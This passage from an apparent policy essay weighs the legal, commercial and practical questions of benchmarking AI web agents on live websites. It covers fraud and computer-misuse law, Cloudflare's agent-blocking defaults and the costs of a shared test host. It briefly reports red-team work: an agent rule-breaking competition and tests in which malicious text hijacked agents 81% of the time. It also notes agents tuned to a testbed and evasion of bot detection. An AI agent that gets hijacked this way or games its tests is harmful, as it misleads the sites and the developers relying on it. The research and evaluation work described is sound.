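The purpose matters because federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements. A lab that opens a free Doodle account for Alex Green receives almost nothing of value, so a charge seems unlikely. The risk is greater if the invented customer collects a sign-up credit, starts a free trial of a paid service, or orders food with a card that can't pay. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain money or property through a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause the other side a financial loss. A plan to reimburse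 the restaurant would therefore help, but might not be a complete defence.

According to an earlier book on phishing research, researchers do not commit fraud, because they do not intend to benefit from the deception. Xiao and colleagues consider the issue "significantly deeper" than that. Their concern is most convincing for identity documents, which separate criminal laws cover. Tests of banks, age checks and insurance applications are therefore riskier than tests of a shopping basket.

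A lab can reduce the deception without using real customers. It can use email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses that it controls, so that it doesn't enter a stranger's details. It can decline credits and trials, and avoid sites that ask for identity documents. If its agent signs its requests, intent to deceive the operator is harder to prove, even though the account name is invented.

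### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Perplexity's successful argument would be harder to make under British law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence also covers enabling someone else's access. A lab that starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function, and in some circumstances a developer might enable the access. The offence requires no minimum loss, and the Act as passed has no defence for research. The government said in December 2025 that it was working on a defence for security researchers, but this would probably not cover ordinary benchmarks.

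The legal risk depends largely on what the tester knows. A tester whose agent reads public pages has a good argument that the site's operator consented to the visits, but no longer has one if the agent returns after a clear refusal. Creating a harmless test account for an invented customer is unlikely to be fraud, because the Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss in money or other property.

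Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to criminalize intentional access to an information system without right, at least where the person bypasses a security measure and the case is not minor. Under its introductory text, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. Evading bot detection is therefore riskier than using an invented name, but national laws can be stricter than the directive.

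Site owners in the EU can still rely on contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database can restrict its use by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects it. However, EU copyright law lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't remove that right. This could protect a university that saves pages for later analysis, but it doesn't entitle an agent to open accounts, fill baskets or place orders.

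## Who would gain, who would pay and who would run it

Permission from a site's owner would remove most of the legal risks described above, but the owner needs a reason to give it. A test visit uses server capacity and staff time without producing a sale or an advertising view. Agent developers have a stronger interest in realistic tests, though not always in independent ones. Someone also has to run the scheme that connects site owners with developers.

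### Shops and ad-funded sites

Marro and colleagues expect agents to benefit sites that sell goods or deliver information and services, such as shops, booking pages and government portals. Many shops already adapt their pages so that chatbots will recommend their products. Sites funded by advertising earn money when a person looks at the page, so even an agent that follows every rule can reduce their income. Marro and colleagues suggest that these sites charge agents for access instead.

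Publishers have also recently given away pages and received few visitors in return. Chowdhury collects Cloudflare's figures on how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends back. In mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. These ratios are too high because visits from phone apps often go uncounted, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. The figures are also weak evidence about agents that buy things. But a test agent sends back no visitors, so a publisher has little reason to treat it better than a crawler.

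Some sites belong to both groups. Amazon sells products and also charges sellers for prominent placement, which is worth less if an agent goes straight to the cheapest item.

Even a shop that welcomes agents gains from a test only if it learns something from the results. Suppose agents attempt 2,000 purchases a month at a shop that earns $8 per order, and the test reveals a checkout fault that blocks 5% of them. Fixing the fault would bring in $800 a month, so the shop would recover a $3,000 legal bill for the access agreement in under four months. A shop where agents attempt only 50 purchases a month would need more than 12 years to recover the same bill.

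Test results could also help site owners decide which agents to admit. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls over agents that act for individual people, and Cloudflare's *Changelog* explains that owners can now set a separate rule for each of the most common of these agents. Owners choosing between them would benefit from knowing which agents order the wrong item or ignore a request for confirmation.

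### Cloudflare's default

More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, so its default settings affect many site owners who never change them. On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that, for domains joining from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages that display ads. The block would cover both agents that fetch pages for chatbots and agents that operate a browser. They reasoned that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. Owners could change the setting on any plan, including the free one.

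Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. Lee's *Say it once*, posted on 21 August, said that new customers would start with no blocks unless they stated that they earn money from pages with ads. For those who do, the post describes a default against AI training but mentions none for agents. Blaze Commerce's guide for shop owners, *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, reports that these sites still start with agents blocked on pages with ads, and that existing sites got the same rule if they had switched on Cloudflare's older "Block AI bots" option. So a new shop without ads starts open to agents, but a new publisher probably starts with them blocked on pages with ads.

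A site open to agents may still block a test agent. Lee and Becker explain that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. To get a bot verified, its operator has to show that it represents the bot honestly and doesn't abuse its access. A verified bot is still subject to the site's rule for its category. A lab would therefore need both Cloudflare's approval and a site that admits agents.

### Rules at Amazon and eBay

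Amazon's Conditions of Use, at issue in its dispute with Perplexity, require agents to identify themselves and prohibit unauthorised ones. The eBay user agreement that took effect on 20 February 2026 is more explicit. It prohibits automated access without prior permission, including by shopping agents, bots driven by language models and any process that places orders without human review. An unattended benchmark run that submits an order closely fits the last category. eBay could approve a test, but a lab would have to negotiate the terms itself.

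### What owners have to fear

**Load** on the sites is the easiest concern to check. *ClawBench* made 1,224 runs on 144 sites, an average of 8.5 per site. The table compares this with two hypothetical cases on the same 153 tasks and 144 sites, and assumes that each run loads 50 pages. In the second row, 20 agents attempt every task three times in each of four rounds a year. The third row is a training run with 500 steps, and in each step a model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks and learns from the results.

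| Use of the sites | Total runs | Runs per site | Page loads per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawBench*, eight models | 1,224 | 8.5 | 425 |
| Shared test scheme, one year | 36,720 | 255 | 12,750 |
| One training run | 512,000 | 3,556 | 177,800 |

For a site with a million page loads a month, the shared scheme would add about 0.1% to traffic over the year. A week-long training run would add 76% to that week's traffic. Sites therefore have little reason to refuse tests because of load, but good reason to refuse training. A cap on runs per site would allow the tests and prevent training. Very small sites might still want the test runs spread over several days.

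**Published failures** are harder to deal with. Software companies have long tried to control how others report on their products. Oracle's database licences, for example, bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. A shop may worry about a headline saying that agents can't use its checkout, even if the agents are at fault. A test scheme could publish each agent's overall score and give the details for each site only to its owner. This would protect the shops, but outsiders could no longer check whether one badly built site had lowered every score. A reasonable compromise would be to release the details after a year, giving the owner time to fix the page.

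**Helping competitors** would concern retailers most. Amazon's agent, Buy for Me, buys products from other companies' sites. A rival shop that joined the scheme would bear the expense of helping Amazon find that agent's mistakes. The scheme could let site owners exclude particular developers, then compare agents only on the sites open to all of them. But if many owners excluded the same developer, few sites would remain for the comparison.

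**Training on test data** is the best-founded fear because no technical control can prevent it. When a lab tests a commercial agent, the agent usually sends screenshots or page text to its developer's servers, so both the lab and the developer have to promise the site owner not to train on the material.

Site owners already accept a promise of this kind from search companies. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting still lets in the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both search and training. The site then relies on those companies to respect its stated preference. Owners take that risk because they want search traffic, and a test offers them much less in return.

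A test environment can at least make it easier to detect when someone breaks a promise not to train on its data. The owner could include invented products that appear nowhere else. If a later model can describe one without visiting the site, someone has probably trained it on the test data. A model that can't describe any of them may still have been trained on that data.

Cloudflare is also testing a label for what visitors may keep. Lee and Becker define three levels: store nothing, index and quote, or reproduce in full. None of them suits a benchmark, which has to keep recordings but doesn't need to republish the pages.

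### What agent developers would accept

Developers have accepted independent tests when they could agree the terms privately. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US government's AI institute access to new models before release. Developers are less likely to accept a public scheme with the same rules for everyone, because they can't choose the tasks, the judge or the date. The result may also be worse than the developer's own, as Operator's was in the harder WebVoyager audit.

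The best incentive for developers to take part would be better access to sites. Marro and colleagues argue that developers will support permission files because agents that follow the rules are less likely to run into blocks and CAPTCHAs. The same argument applies to tests if site owners use the results to decide which agents to admit. If owners ignore the results, a developer with a weak agent gains nothing by taking part.

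Developers also can't fully prevent independent tests, since a lab can usually buy a subscription. But a lab that tests without the developer's consent risks losing its account, and it can't offer site owners any promise from the developer about training.

Large developers may need a shared scheme less because they have private arrangements:

- When OpenAI launched Operator, it was working with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline, StubHub, Uber and other companies whose sites the agent might use.
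- In August 2025, Cloudflare began recognising "signed agents". The first group included ChatGPT's agent and Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for other developers' agents.
- Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that it was working with OpenAI to help AI find useful content with fewer wasted requests.
- Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft for crawlers that serve both search and training.

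The last two concern finding and crawling content more than operating websites, so they don't show that these companies' agents complete more checkouts. But any private access can distort a comparison, since an agent may score higher only because a site has agreed to let it in. Each developer should therefore disclose its arrangements with the sites in the test and with the networks that protect them. A newcomer without such arrangements has more to gain from a public scheme, which would give it access and evidence to show other sites.

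### Possible hosts

The host would hold the agreements, admit agents, run the tests and publish the results. Five candidates for this role differ mainly in their purpose and in whom they depend on. The last two columns are assessments based on those differences.

| Host | Mandate | Main conflict of interest | Who might lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Research and publication | Funding or computing credits from AI companies | Site owners who want a long-term contract |
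| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks from advanced AI | Relies on developers' voluntary cooperation | Developers of small or low-risk agents |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary standards, and tests related to national security | Also promotes American industry | Chinese developers |
| Industry consortium | Whatever its members agree | Members' own agents and sites are in the test | Companies that can't afford to join |
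| Cloudflare | Serving its customers | Sells bot defences and runs software for agent developers | Sites on other networks; agents it doesn't verify |

A university group could start soonest. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard already runs other teams' benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web, with shared software and published costs. Universities also have ethics boards and a tradition of publishing unwelcome results. But site owners need a contact they can reach for years, which universities may struggle to provide because grants end and students leave.

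Either government institute could persuade large developers to take part, but both are better suited to security tests than to comparing how well agents shop or book hotels, which is far from their main work. In 2025, the UK institute supported a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make agents break their rules. Participants attempted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. CAISI, under its earlier name, tested whether malicious text could hijack an agent in a simulated workplace. New attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest earlier one. In February 2026, CAISI began an initiative on standards for agents, which could include standard terms for testing them.

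Consortia have run trusted benchmarks in other parts of AI. MLCommons, whose members include large technology companies, publishes standard tests of computing speed and a chatbot safety test that uses 12,000 secret prompts. It could apply the same methods to web agents, although its members would be voting on rules for their own products. A newer coalition is working on how agents identify themselves. Rijo reports that it is taking its proposals to the IETF but that its members are unnamed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes site owners and independent researchers.

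Cloudflare could make the largest difference with the least work. Its directory of bots has 11 categories, including security testing, price scraping and checkout on behalf of users, but none for agent evaluation. If Cloudflare added one, a site owner could admit approved test agents with a single setting instead of writing a special rule.

Cloudflare also has part of the technology for defences that log but do not block. Its new system, Precursor, detects bots by their behaviour during a session and has a monitor mode. Cloudflare says detections in this mode don't affect the visitor's bot score or its clearance to continue. A site owner could use the mode on a test copy of the site, though Cloudflare's other detection methods might still block the agent.

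But Cloudflare's conflicts are the most serious of the five. It would be judging agents whose developers are its partners or customers, on sites that pay it to keep bots out. It could also punish a developer that criticises the results by removing its trusted status across Cloudflare's network, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". Before the new controls existed, a 2025 article in Tech Policy Press warned that one-click blocking made Cloudflare "a central arbiter of what information flows on the internet" and called for open, community-driven alternatives.

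Several bodies could share the work. A university or nonprofit could choose the tasks, decide who takes part and publish the scores. The role of Cloudflare and its competitors would be limited to letting approved agents through when a site's owner asks. The companies that sell access would then not control the scores, and the arrangement would work for sites on more than one network. The government institutes could contribute security tasks without running the rest.

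### What it would cost to run

A central host would cut the number of agreements between 20 developers and 144 sites from 2,880 to 164, because each developer and each site would sign once with the host instead of with each other. This table estimates the yearly work for the shared scheme used in the load calculation. The hours are assumptions, and the price per run is the average from the Princeton leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of various kinds.

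| Work | Assumption | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Replace tasks | 51 per round, three hours each | 612 hours |
| Check the judge's verdicts | 5% of runs, ten minutes each | 306 hours |
| Maintain agreements | 164, ten hours each | 1,640 hours |
| Run the agents | 36,720 runs at $1.84 | About $68,000 |

The work needs about one and a half full-time staff, who would spend nearly two-thirds of their time on agreements. Standardizing the terms of those agreements would therefore save more money than improving the test software. The estimate doesn't include the initial negotiations, insurance, or any test environments the owners build.

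Developers are the obvious source of funds because they gain the most, but a host that depends on their fees may hesitate to publish a bad score. That pressure would be lower if developers paid a flat fee before the test and public money or grants covered the fee for small developers. Site owners should not have to pay, since many already have little reason to join.

For **upkeep**, the host would have to keep checking which sites block agents, since Online-Mind2Web's one-time screening soon went out of date. Cloudflare has replaced the numbered versions of its main detection model with one that retrains more often, so testers can no longer report which version an agent faced. Agents therefore need to run in the same week for a fair comparison.

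Keeping tasks secret stops developers from preparing answers in advance, but an agent that runs through its developer's servers reveals each task to that developer on the first run. The host therefore has to keep writing new tasks, and all agents should attempt them at about the same time.

**Agents tuned to the testbed** could do well there and poorly elsewhere. The host can check for this by comparing an agent's scores on public practice tasks and new secret ones of similar difficulty. With 153 tasks in each set and a success rate near 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of about ten points, so this comparison can detect only heavy tuning. New sites would make a better test than new tasks on familiar sites, but each new site requires another access agreement.

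Admission rules should limit how often a developer can try. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its best score from ten runs through 153 tasks could average as much as 76% by luck. Meta, for example, privately tested 27 versions of its models on the chatbot ranking site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The host should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish the results of all of them. It should also admit any developer that can name a responsible person, sign its agent's requests and accept the terms. Applicants should get a decision by a set deadline and be able to appeal it. Without those protections, the scheme could become the kind of approved list that EFF fears.

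**Liability** may determine which organizations are willing to host. Because the host signs agreements with both site owners and developers, an owner will call the host first when an agent places 40 unwanted orders. A small nonprofit couldn't absorb a large claim, and a university's lawyers might not let it take the risk. Each developer could pay a deposit that covers its agent's mistakes up to a fixed limit, with insurance for larger losses. Limiting the first rounds to test environments and read-only tasks would keep losses small while the host and its insurer learn how often things go wrong.
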